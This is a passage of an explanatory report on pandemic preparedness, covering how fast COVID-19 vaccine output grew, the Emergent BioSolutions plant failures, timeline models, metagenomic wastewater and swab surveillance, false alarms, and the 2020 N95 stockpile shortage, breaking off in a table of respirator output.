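| End of 2020 | No firm total | About 10 million |
| End of June 2021 | At least 3 billion | About 3 billion |
| September 2021 | 7.5 billion | About 6 billion |
| End of 2021 | 10.9–11.2 billion | About 9 billion |

The September figure is from *Momentum of COVID-19 vaccine manufacturing scale up sufficient for step change*, a statement by IFPMA, the international drug industry association. The lower December estimate is from the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *COVID-19 vaccine production, to December 31st 2021*. The higher one is from IFPMA's *11 billion COVID-19 vaccines produced in 2021*, published before the year ended. For June, the number of doses given is a minimum for the number made.

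Output rose unevenly. In September, IFPMA said that manufacturers were making 1.5 billion doses a month and would reach a total of 12 billion by the end of the year. They fell about a billion short. The Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy reports that they made just over 1.5 billion in December, more than 50% above November's output. So 1.5 billion a month was the output in the best months, and the industry sustained closer to a billion a month that autumn.

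Poor countries received very little of this for most of the year. COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, sent its first shipments to Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire at the end of February 2021, less than three months after Britain began vaccinating. Export restrictions then stopped most deliveries from one of its main suppliers, Hatchett told McKinsey. That supplier was the Serum Institute, whose doses India kept for its own epidemic. A fire had also left the institute making about 60 million doses a month instead of the expected 100 million, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*.

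In early 2021, there was too little COVID-19 vaccine for everyone who wanted it. By the end of the year, enough doses had been made to give two each to more than two-thirds of the world's population, but Amnesty International found that just over 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated. Distribution had become a larger problem than total supply.

### Transferring, converting and building

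A company can increase output by teaching another manufacturer its process, by converting a plant that makes something else or by building a new one. The time these take differs greatly:

| Route | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a vaccine maker | Serum Institute, June 2020 to January 2021 | About 7 months, including the wait for authorisation |
| Conversion of a plant | BioNTech in Marburg, September 2020 to April 2021 | About 7 months |
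| New plant | Moderna in Melbourne, March 2022 to December 2024 | About 33 months, before the first approved doses |

To take over a vaccine manufacturing process, a new plant has to find suitable equipment, train its staff and show that its product matches the original. Oxford's scientists planned for such transfers from early 2020 because they expected manufacturing to limit vaccination more than trials would. *Manufacturing a chimpanzee adenovirus-vectored SARS-CoV-2 vaccine to meet global needs* describes how they chose standard equipment and a productive process that many factories could use, with a modelled cost of less than one euro per dose before filling.

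The Serum Institute had millions of doses waiting when India authorised the vaccine in January 2021, so the transfer took less than seven months. But AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million doses to the European Union in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of what it had agreed to supply, and blamed low yields at a Belgian plant. Running the same process at more sites increases supply, but output can vary from site to site.

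BioNTech's conversion of the Marburg plant is one of the fastest on record. The company announced on 17 September 2020 that it was buying the plant from Novartis. BioProcess International reports that the site had long made vaccines and, more recently, antibodies. It therefore already had suitable equipment, and an experienced team of 300 people came with it, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *BioNTech acquires German manufacturing site to boost COVID-19 vaccine production* (2020).

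BioNTech began making mRNA at the former Novartis plant in early February 2021, less than five months after announcing the purchase. It set aside February and March for validation, which uses test batches to prove that a plant can make the product consistently (BioNTech, 2021). BioNTech's own laboratory and a German government institute both checked the quality. European regulators approved the plant in late March, and the company expected the first doses in the second half of April (Fierce Pharma, *BioNTech nabs EU approval for former Novartis plant*).

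The plant was designed to reach a billion doses a year. BioNTech (2021) put one batch at about eight million doses, so this would take 125 batches a year, or one roughly every three days. By then the workforce had grown to 400, half of them on round-the-clock shifts. The plant did not fill vials, so its output added to the load on vial-filling lines elsewhere. Converting a plant also takes capacity away from other products. Kis and colleagues warn that lost production of childhood vaccines could cause more harm than the pandemic, especially in Africa.

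Building a plant normally takes years. Moderna signed an agreement with the Australian government in March 2022, broke ground in Melbourne that December and opened the plant two years later. It still needed regulatory approval to sell what it made there. The planned capacity was up to 100 million doses a year, a tenth of the Marburg plant's.

Nobody has yet shown that prefabricated factories can avoid this delay. BioNTech broke ground in Kigali, Rwanda, in June 2022 on a plant made of shipping containers and planned to make the first validation batches in 2025. Neither company was working in an emergency, and demand for COVID-19 vaccines was already falling. With unlimited money and governments removing obstacles, building a new plant in a year and a half seems possible, but nobody has demonstrated it for a vaccine at this scale.

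Expanding a working site is quicker. Pfizer added two rooms for making lipid particles at its Michigan plant, using 13,000 square feet of modules shipped from Texas. Pfizer's *Shot of a Lifetime* reports that this plant and another in Belgium reached more than 100 million doses a month. Both sites already had trained staff, power, water systems and filling lines.

### What went wrong in Baltimore

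The contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions shows how little use a reserved factory may be. In 2012, the US government gave Emergent a contract to expand its Bayview plant in Baltimore so that it could make 50 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine within four months of an emergency. On 24 May 2020, the government awarded Emergent $628 million to make COVID-19 vaccines for AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson.

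Auditors had already found that the plant wasn't ready. In April 2020, BARDA reported failures in the plant's quality systems, and the FDA found that staff lacked training and that the plant did too little to keep products apart. These details come from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The subcommittee's Democratic majority had a political interest in blaming the Trump administration for the contract, but the report relies largely on company emails and inspection records.

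Emergent started making commercial batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July, before it had corrected all the faults. That summer, the company told the government that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. Microbes contaminated seven AstraZeneca batches in October and November. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson discovered that a batch of its vaccine contained material from AstraZeneca's. The government stopped production in April, and the FDA did not allow it to resume until late July.

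By then, Emergent's failures had led to the destruction of about 240 million doses. These included 195 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine, each of which could have fully vaccinated someone when most countries had almost no vaccine. The FDA eventually released 180 million other doses that Emergent had made before the shutdown.

In its second attempt, Emergent made 15 new batches, about 225 million doses, between August 2021 and February 2022. Johnson & Johnson rejected or abandoned six of them, and the others also proved unusable, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). In total, 525 million doses were wasted, including some that expired in storage, and only about a quarter of what the plant made was usable.

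Marburg and Bayview both had buildings and equipment in 2020 and started making COVID-19 vaccine within five months of a deal. Marburg had an experienced team and one product, while Bayview had many new recruits and two viral vector vaccines that could contaminate each other.

### How many months for 8 billion people?

Suppose output rises steadily from zero to *M* doses a month over *r* months and then stays there. Manufacturers reach a total of *D* doses after

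*t = D/M + r/2*

months, provided that output has stopped rising by then. If they get there sooner, the time is √(2*rD/M*). Counting from the start of large-scale production, this gives:

| Highest monthly output | Months to reach it | Two doses each (16 billion) | One dose each (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 22 months | 14 months |
| 1.5 billion | 12 | 16.7 months | 11.3 months |
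| 1.5 billion | 3 | 12.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 3 billion | 12 | 11.3 months | 8 months |
| 3 billion | 3 | 6.8 months | 4.2 months |

The second row is closest to what happened in 2021. It implies 9 billion doses in the first year, somewhat fewer than manufacturers made, but it also assumes that they could sustain their best monthly output. Having the same factories ready beforehand, so that output peaks after three months instead of 12, saves four and a half months. Doubling the number of factories without having them ready sooner saves slightly more time than that. With both changes, making two doses for everyone still takes almost seven months, on top of the time needed to develop the vaccine, although some doses can be made at risk during the trials.

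A vaccine that works after one dose would save four to eight months in most of these cases without any new factories for bulk vaccine or vials. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine showed that this is possible, although its recipients later needed boosters.

Reducing the RNA in each dose also helps, but only with the steps before filling. Moderna's first COVID-19 vaccine contained 100 micrograms and Pfizer's 30, so the same quantity of RNA makes more than three times as many Pfizer doses. Kis and colleagues calculated that making 8 billion 100-microgram doses in a year would take 21 to 31 plants, each with one of the largest production lines they considered feasible. A single smaller line would be enough if each dose contained 1 microgram.

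Such small doses might be possible with self-amplifying RNA, which copies itself inside the body's cells. Japan approved one such COVID-19 vaccine in 2023, with 5 micrograms per dose, but going lower has been harder. Imperial College London's 1-microgram candidate, the basis for the model's estimate, produced antibodies in only some of the volunteers in its first trial. CureVac's vaccine used 12 micrograms of ordinary mRNA, which may have been too little.

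If developers got the dose down to 1 microgram, they would soon have more bulk vaccine than they could put into vials. One proposed solution is to use plastic bags that hold 200 or 400 doses each. Kis and colleagues estimate that a single filling line could bag more than a billion doses a month if the vaccine tolerated the packaging and storage. Large bags would suit a mass vaccination site, such as a stadium, better than a village clinic, where staff might have to throw most of the contents away.

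The people who need a vaccine first are a much smaller group. For COVID-19, Kis and colleagues count about 2.4 billion older people, adults with other illnesses and front-line workers. If production grew as it did in 2021, manufacturers would have enough for two doses each after nine months, provided nobody else received any. Making enough for the whole world would take nearly 17 months.

Hatchett suggested to McKinsey that early detection and good control of an outbreak might reduce the need to 100 million doses. Starting from zero, the industry of 2021 could have made that many in about five weeks. But 100 million would be enough only if the disease spread slowly enough to contain. If a disease like COVID-19 had already reached most countries, that many doses would protect health workers and few other people.

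### Keeping factories ready

Surge capacity is production capacity that can switch quickly to a new vaccine in an emergency. Governments can keep it available by paying a company an annual fee to reserve part of a plant. In 2023, the European Commission signed contracts with four groups of manufacturers to reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year. The contracts cost up to €160 million a year, or about €0.49 per dose of capacity.

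At the same price, reserving the world's best monthly output of 2021 would cost about €9 billion a year. That is a lot for health ministries but very little compared with the damage from COVID-19, which Kis and colleagues estimate at over $10 trillion. The comparison assumes that the plants would work when needed, and Emergent's did not.

mRNA plants should be cheaper to keep partly idle than viral vector plants. Kis and colleagues found that most of the cost of mRNA production is ingredients, which a company needn't buy when it isn't making anything. A viral vector plant spends most of its money on buildings and staff, and these cost almost as much when the tanks are empty. But their model counts the cost of labour, not the loss of skill. Workers who don't make vaccines forget procedures or leave, suppliers turn to other customers, and regulators have no recent batches to inspect. Hatchett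 told McKinsey that a plant built and then mothballed until the next pandemic would not be very functional.

The alternative is to keep plants busy with routine vaccines. Britain and Australia do this through long-term agreements with Moderna, which makes seasonal vaccines in each country and gives that country priority access in a pandemic. But routine demand can fall. BioNTech announced in 2025 that it would cut 250 to 350 jobs at its Marburg plant by the end of 2027, despite the plant's earlier success.

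Regional production faces the same problem. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that Afrigen and Biovac in South Africa and the Institut Pasteur de Dakar in Senegal are among the African manufacturers expanding their capacity. They will struggle to keep trained staff unless African governments and Gavi buy routine vaccines from them, even if Indian vaccines cost less.

CEPI wants to secure access to regional manufacturing capacity for 1–2 billion doses under its 2027 to 2031 plan, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. If that means doses per year, reserving it at the European price would cost roughly €500 million to €1 billion a year. CEPI's entire budget averages about $720 million a year, so it can't rely on reservation fees alone and would need cheaper arrangements with plants that already have regular customers.

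A contract may also go unfulfilled in an emergency. CEPI's early investments could have given COVAX the right to buy up to three billion doses before anyone else, but this did not help when a government stopped exports. Spreading factories across more countries reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because most of those factories would still import enzymes, lipids and vials.

### From the factory to the arm

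By January 2022, manufacturers had made 12.1 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses and health workers had given 9.2 billion, according to EFPIA, the European drug industry's association. EFPIA took the gap as evidence that production was no longer the bottleneck. It had an interest in saying so, because its members were resisting demands to give up their patents. Some of the unused doses were in transit or awaiting release, but the gap of almost 3 billion was about two months of production, more than ordinary delays would explain.

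Many doses arrived in places that could not use them in time. Pfizer's vaccine originally needed storage at −70°C and Moderna's at −20°C, and many clinics in poor countries had neither kind of freezer. In December 2021, Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses, many of which rich countries had donated with only weeks of shelf life left.

The number of vaccinators would also limit a faster campaign. At the peak in mid-2021, the world gave a little over 40 million doses a day, with China accounting for a large share. If factories made 3 billion doses a month, or 100 million a day, health services would have to more than double that record pace to use them all. Governments could prepare by training people to give injections and planning large vaccination sites, which takes far less time than building a factory.

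Uptake is harder to plan for. Anyone over 16 in the United States could get a COVID-19 vaccine from April 2021, yet almost a fifth of the population, including many young children, never had one. Suppose a disease stops spreading once two-thirds of people are immune, a vaccine prevents 80% of infections, and nobody has immunity from infection. Then 83% of the population must take the vaccine to stop the spread. That is slightly more than the share of Americans who ever took a dose.

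## How early could metagenomic surveillance detect a new pathogen, and how long does it take to build?

Developers can't start work on a vaccine until someone has found the virus. The virus that causes COVID-19 had probably been infecting people for more than a month before doctors in Wuhan recognised a new disease. Metagenomic sequencing could shorten such delays because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, so laboratories don't have to decide beforehand which pathogen to look for.

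### Why the first COVID-19 cases went unnoticed

In 2022, Jonathan Pekar and colleagues used early virus genomes to estimate that SARS-CoV-2 first passed to people around 18 November 2019, although any date from late October to early December was plausible. Wuhan's health authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December. The detection delay was therefore about six weeks, but could have been anywhere from roughly three to ten.

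Much of that time passed before any doctor could have noticed anything. People typically felt ill about five days after infection, and the minority who needed hospital care usually went about a week later. Doctors then tested them for influenza and other familiar diseases. Negative results caused little alarm because hospitals never find the cause of many winter pneumonias. The usual test, PCR, looks for a chosen stretch of genetic material, so it detects only the pathogens it was designed for. Routine tests missed Bundibugyo virus in 2026 for the same reason.

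Metagenomic sequencing found the new coronavirus in Wuhan, but only when the outbreak was already weeks old. On 24 December 2019, a hospital sent fluid from a patient's lungs to a commercial laboratory, which identified a virus resembling SARS about three days later. A public sequence followed two weeks after that. When the first confirmed American patient landed on 15 January 2020, nobody was testing passengers or aircraft wastewater, according to CBS News.

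### From a sample to an alarm

A surveillance programme first has to choose what to sample. A wastewater sample, usually collected over 24 hours, can represent a whole city, including people without symptoms, but most of its genetic material comes from bacteria. Aircraft wastewater comes from long-distance travellers, who can carry a pathogen between continents in a day, and it may also be easier to search. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) argues that detection can depend less on whom a programme samples than on how much other microbes obscure the virus. Nasal swabs contain far less unrelated material, but someone has to collect them person by person.

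In the laboratory, staff concentrate the virus particles by filtering or spinning the sample, then extract the RNA and DNA. They convert the RNA to DNA and attach short tags that the sequencing machine needs. The machine produces millions or billions of short sequences, called reads. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags any that resemble dangerous pathogens or look out of place. This can work even for a new virus, because it usually has recognisable relatives, as the one in Wuhan did. Experts then check the flagged reads and try to confirm the result with another test.

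The time each step takes varies between laboratories, but these are reasonable estimates:

| Step | Wastewater | Nasal swabs |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1 day | Hours |
| Transport | 1–2 days | Hours, if the laboratory is nearby |
| Extraction and preparation | 1–2 days | Hours |
| Sequencing | 1–2 days | Hours to a day |
| Computer analysis | Hours | Hours |
| Expert review and confirmation | Hours to several days | Hours to several days |

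Samples are also held up until couriers and staff are available and there are enough samples to fill a machine. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that runs one of the largest programmes, said its fastest time from taking a wastewater sample to notifying a local health partner was seven days. It hopes to reach five days, and eventually three with much more money. Dustin Hill, who led a study of coronavirus sequences in New York State's wastewater, said results could take up to 14 days and blamed organisation and logistics more than science, according to laSexta's *La diversidad genética del SARS-CoV-2 en aguas residuales anticipa repuntes de covid*.

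Infrequent sampling adds to the delay. If a programme samples a city once a week and virus enters the sewers at a random time, the next sample is an average of three and a half days away.

### How much sequencing it takes

The expected number of reads from a pathogen is

*R = N × s*,

where *N* is the total number of reads and *s* is the pathogen's share of the genetic material. When few people are infected, the share rises in proportion to the number of infections. If *s₁* is the share when 1% of the population catches the disease in a week, then at a weekly incidence of *i* per cent, *s = s₁ × i*.

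In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated *s₁* by comparing sequencing data with local infection rates. For the COVID-19 virus, their estimates ranged from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ across three American studies. A billion reads would therefore contain about 240 from the virus in the most sensitive study and, on average, fewer than one in the least sensitive. Rain, other waste in the sewers, temperature and laboratory methods could all contribute to this difference of more than 600-fold.

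Because reads accumulate from week to week, Grimm and colleagues count a virus as detected once the total reaches a threshold *T*. If the programme sequences *N* reads every week, the percentage of people who have been infected by then is roughly

*c = T / (N × s₁)*.

With a billion reads a week, a threshold of 100 and the most sensitive method, the programme would detect a new pathogen once about 0.4% of people had been infected. For the least sensitive method, the formula gives more than 100%, so the programme would never reach its threshold at that depth.

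Ten times as much sequencing would detect the virus when a tenth as many people had been infected. During exponential growth, a *k*-fold improvement in sensitivity gains

*d × log₂(k)*

days, where *d* is the doubling time. A tenfold improvement gains 23 days if infections double every seven days, 13 days if they double every four, and 100 days if they double every 30.

Faster laboratory work saves the same number of days whatever the pathogen. Cutting processing time from seven days to three saves four days, as much as doubling the amount of sequencing would save when infections double every four days. If infections double every 30 days, about 10% more sequencing would save the same four days.

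The cost depends heavily on the virus and the method. Grimm and colleagues estimated the annual cost of detecting two kinds of virus at a single site:

| Virus and method | Detection at 1% infected | Detection at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | $52,000–141,000 | $141,000–5.9 million |
| COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000–11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| COVID-19 virus, with capture probes | $69,000–101,000 | $69,000–287,000 |

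Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut and people shed large amounts of it in their faeces. Capture probes are short pieces of genetic material that pull chosen viruses out of a sample. They make monitoring known viruses much cheaper, but detecting an entirely new pathogen still requires untargeted sequencing.

These estimates use wastewater samples from 2020 to 2022, and sequencing has become much cheaper since Grimm and colleagues began the work. In April 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, the former name of SecureBio's detection group, put the price at less than $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. (A read pair comes from the two ends of one fragment.) The group calculated that if a virus shed like influenza A, flagging it before 2% of people had been infected would still take three runs a week on one of the largest sequencing machines.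 Those runs would produce about 75 billion read pairs a week and cost up to $3.9 million a year.

### Whether wastewater would have beaten Wuhan's doctors

If infections in Wuhan doubled every four to seven days from 18 November, between 70 and 1,700 people had caught the virus by the end of December. In a city of about 11 million, even the higher figure is less than 0.02%. A wastewater system that needed 1% of people to be infected would have detected the outbreak weeks after doctors did, and one that needed 0.01% would have detected it little or no earlier than they did.

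Wastewater sequencing therefore can't replace alert hospitals, at least for a disease that causes severe pneumonia within a fortnight. It would help more with a disease that is mild in most people, resembles something common or takes years to cause illness. HIV, for example, had spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Wastewater sequencing could also show that a virus already found in one city had reached others where doctors weren't yet testing for it.

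SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* concludes from a pilot in winter 2024–25 that, for the same money, swabs could detect some respiratory viruses earlier than untargeted wastewater sequencing. The main limit is how many people are swabbed. If a fraction *p* of people carry the virus, the chance that *n* swabs include at least one of them is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. SecureBio collected about 12,000 swabs in Boston during the 2025–26 respiratory season, or roughly 450 a week if the season lasted six months. At that rate, a virus carried by one person in 500 would have about a 60% chance of appearing in a given week's swabs.

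The amount of virus varies greatly from person to person. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* models pools of 100 swabs when 1% of people catch a COVID-like virus each week. In the model, the virus's mean share of the genetic material is about 150 times its median share, because a few people with very large amounts carry most of the virus. A swab programme may therefore find a virus very early or miss it for weeks, depending on who happens to take part.

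### The largest network so far

*A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which began at MIT. The observatory now works with university laboratories in a network called CASPER, which sequences wastewater from American cities without choosing pathogens in advance. Philanthropists pay for much of the work. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that the software raises automatic alerts for known dangerous pathogens and flags signs of genetic engineering. One flag came from a harmless modified virus used in vaccine research near a sampling site.

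Between December 2023 and December 2025, the CASPER network collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). Each sample produced about a billion read pairs. Trends in the sequencing data followed those in PCR and clinical data for COVID-19, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus. The network also detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle. The *2025 annual report* (2026) from Lungfish, a partner laboratory, describes weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states.

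By March 2026, CASPER had detected measles 21 times. One detection traced back to a single case among more than a million people, which suggests far higher sensitivity than the influenza estimate does. But a few reads can be enough to recognise a familiar virus, and one lucky detection is weak evidence of average sensitivity. SecureBio acknowledges that it doesn't know how many measles cases its sites missed. No one has yet used the network to discover a new human pathogen, so there are only estimates of how well it would do that.

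The computer analysis has improved faster than the laboratory work. As the data grew, flagged reads were becoming too numerous for people to review. SecureBio now has AI models judge the flagged reads using a search tool and written criteria, and says this has cut the human workload by about 80%.

### What governments were doing in 2025 and 2026

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has sampled international travellers since September 2021. Arriving passengers volunteer nasal swabs, and a later pilot added aircraft wastewater. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst report that the programme found two Omicron subvariants of the COVID-19 virus six weeks before other countries reported them. The programme was looking for variants of a known virus, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

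In its 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed a "Biothreat Radar" that would add metagenomic sequencing to the traveller programme and other CDC work, with results within 24 hours. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published a plan for its main parts:

| Part of the plan | Annual cost | Expected detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs at 20 airports | $44 million | Before 0.015% of air travellers are infected |
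| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10 million | Before 0.04% of travellers are infected |
| Patient samples that tested negative for known pathogens | $26 million | No figure given |

With analysis and other costs, the total could reach $100 million a year. The detection figures come from simulations by advocates of the system, and nobody has tested them at this scale. They also refer to the percentage of travellers infected, which could be very different from the percentage infected in the country where the outbreak began. In May 2026, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* still described Biothreat Radar as a proposal.

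Federal spending on genomic surveillance fell from about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025 to roughly $155 million in 2026, and the administration requested $70 million for 2027, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). The earlier budget supported some 1,500 sites covering about 45% of the population. Most of this surveillance looks for pathogens chosen in advance. rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* says no US government programme uses metagenomic sequencing at scale, and recommends starting with 10–20% of the samples that federal programmes already collect.

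Britain has concentrated on hospitals. At St Thomas' Hospital in London, doctors use metagenomic sequencing to diagnose severe respiratory infections, often within hours. In December 2024, the government announced that it would extend the service to up to 30 National Health Service sites. A related programme, mSCAPE, lets public health officials search hospital sequencing data for unusual pathogens. Hospital sequencing finds people who are already ill, but because it helps doctors diagnose patients every day, hospitals have a reason to keep it running between pandemics. The country's public health agency, UKHSA (2025), also launched a project to develop methods for detecting emerging pathogens in wastewater.

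Switzerland monitored about 100 wastewater plants during the COVID-19 pandemic but now monitors ten, according to Mediafax's *De la COVID-19 la următoarea pandemie*. Swiss researchers hope to have tools that identify every virus in a sample within two to six years, if their funding continues. Sweden's plants cover 43% of the population, and monitoring will become a legal duty by the end of July 2027, as Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna för nästa pandemi i Sverige* reports. Swedish officials also keep old samples, which they can check for a new pathogen once someone has identified it. This can show whether the pathogen was already present, but it can't provide the first alarm.

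### How long a national system takes to build

A small pilot can start quickly. The CDC's traveller programme began with a six-week trial and expanded within days when Omicron appeared in November 2021, because contractors were already working at the airports. Building a laboratory team takes longer. San Diego County opened a new public health laboratory in May 2025 and began routine wastewater testing about eight months later, after staff had completed their training and certified the equipment, according to Wastewater Digest's *County of San Diego launches in-house wastewater disease surveillance with public dashboard* (2026). Those were PCR tests for a few known viruses, which are simpler than metagenomics.

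Recruiting sites across a country has taken years. The CDC launched its National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020 and spent more than $500 million on it between 2021 and 2024 (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.*). Most of the money went to more than 50 state and local health departments, and the system grew to over a thousand sites. A metagenomic programme could avoid some of this work by using many of the same sites, unless budget cuts had closed them.

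Sequencing machines are probably not the main obstacle. Taking one sample a week from each of 1,500 sites, at CASPER's usual billion read pairs per sample, would require about 60 of the largest runs every week. Around ten machines working continuously could do this, and the sequencing would cost up to $78 million a year. That is 20 times as much sequencing as in the influenza calculation, so it should detect the same virus when about 0.1% of people have been infected, instead of 2%. If the sites covered 45% of Americans, some 150,000 people in the monitored areas would still have caught it by then.

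Trained staff and data-sharing agreements are harder to obtain. A network needs specialists who can interpret unfamiliar sequences, and few public health staff are trained to do this. Cities, laboratories and health departments have to agree on who may see the data and when to tell the public about a finding. Wastewater and swabs also contain human DNA, which laboratories need to remove before publishing anything.

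The software also needs a baseline of what sewage normally contains. Sewage holds many unknown bacterial viruses and other harmless material, and its contents change with the seasons. A few months of data would reveal the most common false alarms, but covering every season takes a full year. More money could add sites during that year but could not shorten it.

The Institute for Progress estimates that it would take two to three years to build the sampling and sequencing system, and two to four to develop the analysis. That seems reasonable for a country with working wastewater and airport programmes. A partial system covering major airports and a few dozen cities could probably operate within a year, with more false alarms at first. A country without sewers, laboratories or trained staff would need much longer.

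### False alarms

In 2025, a contractor found a sequence in American wastewater that combined fragments of the COVID-19 spike protein with apparently synthetic material. The contractor could not rule out something malicious and sent a highly technical report to public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. Experts took several days to establish that the sequence was laboratory contamination, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

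A large network would regularly produce false alarms. Weekly sampling at 1,500 sites yields 78,000 samples a year, so a false alarm in one sample per 10,000 would mean about eight a year. New pandemics are far rarer, so almost every alarm would be false. If officials closed airports each time, they would soon stop trusting the system. False positives have already damaged state and local officials' trust in BioWatch, an American programme that has monitored city air for biological agents since 2003.

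The usual way to handle false alarms is to start with inexpensive checks. A laboratory can sequence the stored sample again, and a second laboratory can test a fresh one. If these checks wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100, and their errors were independent of the one that caused the alarm, a false alarm would pass them about once every 13 years. The checks delay any larger response by a few days.

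Repeating the test doesn't help when the signal is real but has an unexpected source. In 2024, H5 influenza appeared in wastewater at several American sites and set off demanding investigations. The virus had come from milk-processing plants and water used to wash farm vehicles, with no sign that it came from infected people. Investigators needed to know what flowed into the sewers and whether local people were ill.

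### Cost and coverage

Detecting a respiratory virus at very low prevalence is expensive, which is a serious objection to relying on wastewater alone. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* says decision-makers lack evidence on what different detection systems would cost and how well they would work. Cheaper sequencing helps, but the cost of staff and sample collection hasn't fallen nearly as fast.

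Still, $100 million a year is small compared with the damage from a pandemic. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues estimate that a system like the existing American wastewater network could produce net benefits of almost $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic similar to COVID-19. If the annual chance of such a pandemic is 1%, the expected benefit is about $15 per person, or $5 billion a year for the United States. A metagenomic system that achieved only a tenth of that would still be worth its cost. The calculation assumes that an early warning changes what governments do.

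Coverage is uneven even in rich countries, where many homes use septic tanks instead of sewers. Many of the places where animal viruses infect people have few sewers and even fewer sequencing laboratories. Airport sampling can partly make up for this. St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, modelled the global spread of respiratory diseases and found that 10 to 20 well-placed airports could provide useful early warning. But a disease spreading in a remote province reaches those airports only after infected people begin to fly. Such a network would have been poorly suited to detecting the 2026 Ebola epidemic, which spread through a region with few international travellers.

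### Alarms that nobody acts on

A warning is useful only if someone has the authority to respond. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found no standard rules for deciding how worrying a metagenomic result is or what to do about it. The same result can mean different things in different places. Anthrax DNA in wastewater from Uvalde, Texas, is unsurprising because the bacterium lives in the local environment. A Nipah virus result in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error and would need retesting.

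A decision rule would set out several levels of concern and, for each, who must be told, how quickly, and who may order the next step. A single unfamiliar sequence might lead only to a repeat test. If a second site confirmed it, laboratories could design a PCR test and hospitals could look for patients. Vaccine developers could start as soon as the sequence looked credible, since little is lost if the design goes unused. Travel restrictions would need much stronger evidence. Writing the rule might take months, and officials would also need to agree on it with local health departments and practise using it.

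PulseNet, the American network for tracking food poisoning, is a precedent for building the technology and the response together. When American laboratories began sequencing bacteria from food poisoning cases, the network already had shared methods and trained local staff. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cites estimates that PulseNet prevents 270,000 illnesses and saves $500 million a year. However, foodborne outbreaks happen constantly, so officials get regular practice and can see whether their decisions were right. For a new pandemic, they have to get most of that experience from exercises and smaller outbreaks, such as measles.

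Without a decision rule, officials can easily lose the time gained by better sequencing. If a network detects a virus 23 days earlier but officials spend three weeks arguing over whether the result is real, the response starts only two days sooner.

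## How long does it take to fill stockpiles of respirators, vaccines and medicines?

An early warning is most useful when supplies are already stockpiled. A nurse can use a stored respirator the day it arrives, so the response time is mostly transport and training. Building the stockpile takes much longer, because it can grow only as fast as factories supply it. A government that waits for an outbreak before buying also has to compete with every other buyer.

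### The 2020 mask shortage

An N95 respirator is a disposable mask that seals against the face and filters out at least 95% of airborne particles. A surgical mask fits loosely and mainly protects other people from the wearer. The US government keeps N95s, drugs and vaccines in the Strategic National Stockpile, a network of warehouses. The government sent out more than 85 million N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to the National Academies, and *At the Epicenter of COVID-19* reports that nobody replaced them.

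It is unclear how many N95s the U.S. federal stockpile had left by early 2020. *COVID-19 Related Goods* (U.S. International Trade Commission, 2020) cites figures from two departments, one of fewer than 18 million and the other of 30 million, many of them past their expiry date. American health care normally bought 22 to 42 million N95s a year. In March 2020, hospitals reportedly used 18 times their normal number, which works out to 33 to 63 million a month. At that rate, even 30 million would have lasted only two to four weeks. On 8 April, the government said it was sending out all the protective equipment it had left (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*).

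A six-month supply at the March rate would have been about 200 to 380 million respirators. At pre-pandemic prices of 25 to 65 cents each, they would have cost $50 million to $250 million. The true need was probably larger, since hospitals were already rationing. In a survey that summer, 68% of nurses said they had to reuse their respirators. By then, some sellers were charging as much as $12 each.

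The government refilled the stockpile quickly once supply recovered. It had more than 122 million N95s by the end of October and 142 million by late November, according to Wyoming Public Media (2020). But by then the United States was importing about 500 million a month and making over 100 million.

### How fast factories expanded

China and the United States both multiplied their N95 output, but on very different schedules. The figures below are in millions of N95s a month, with China's daily figures multiplied by 30.

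| Date | China | United States | 3M's US plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 20–30 | 22 |
| 1 February 2020 | 7 | | |
| 24 February 2020 | 32 | | |
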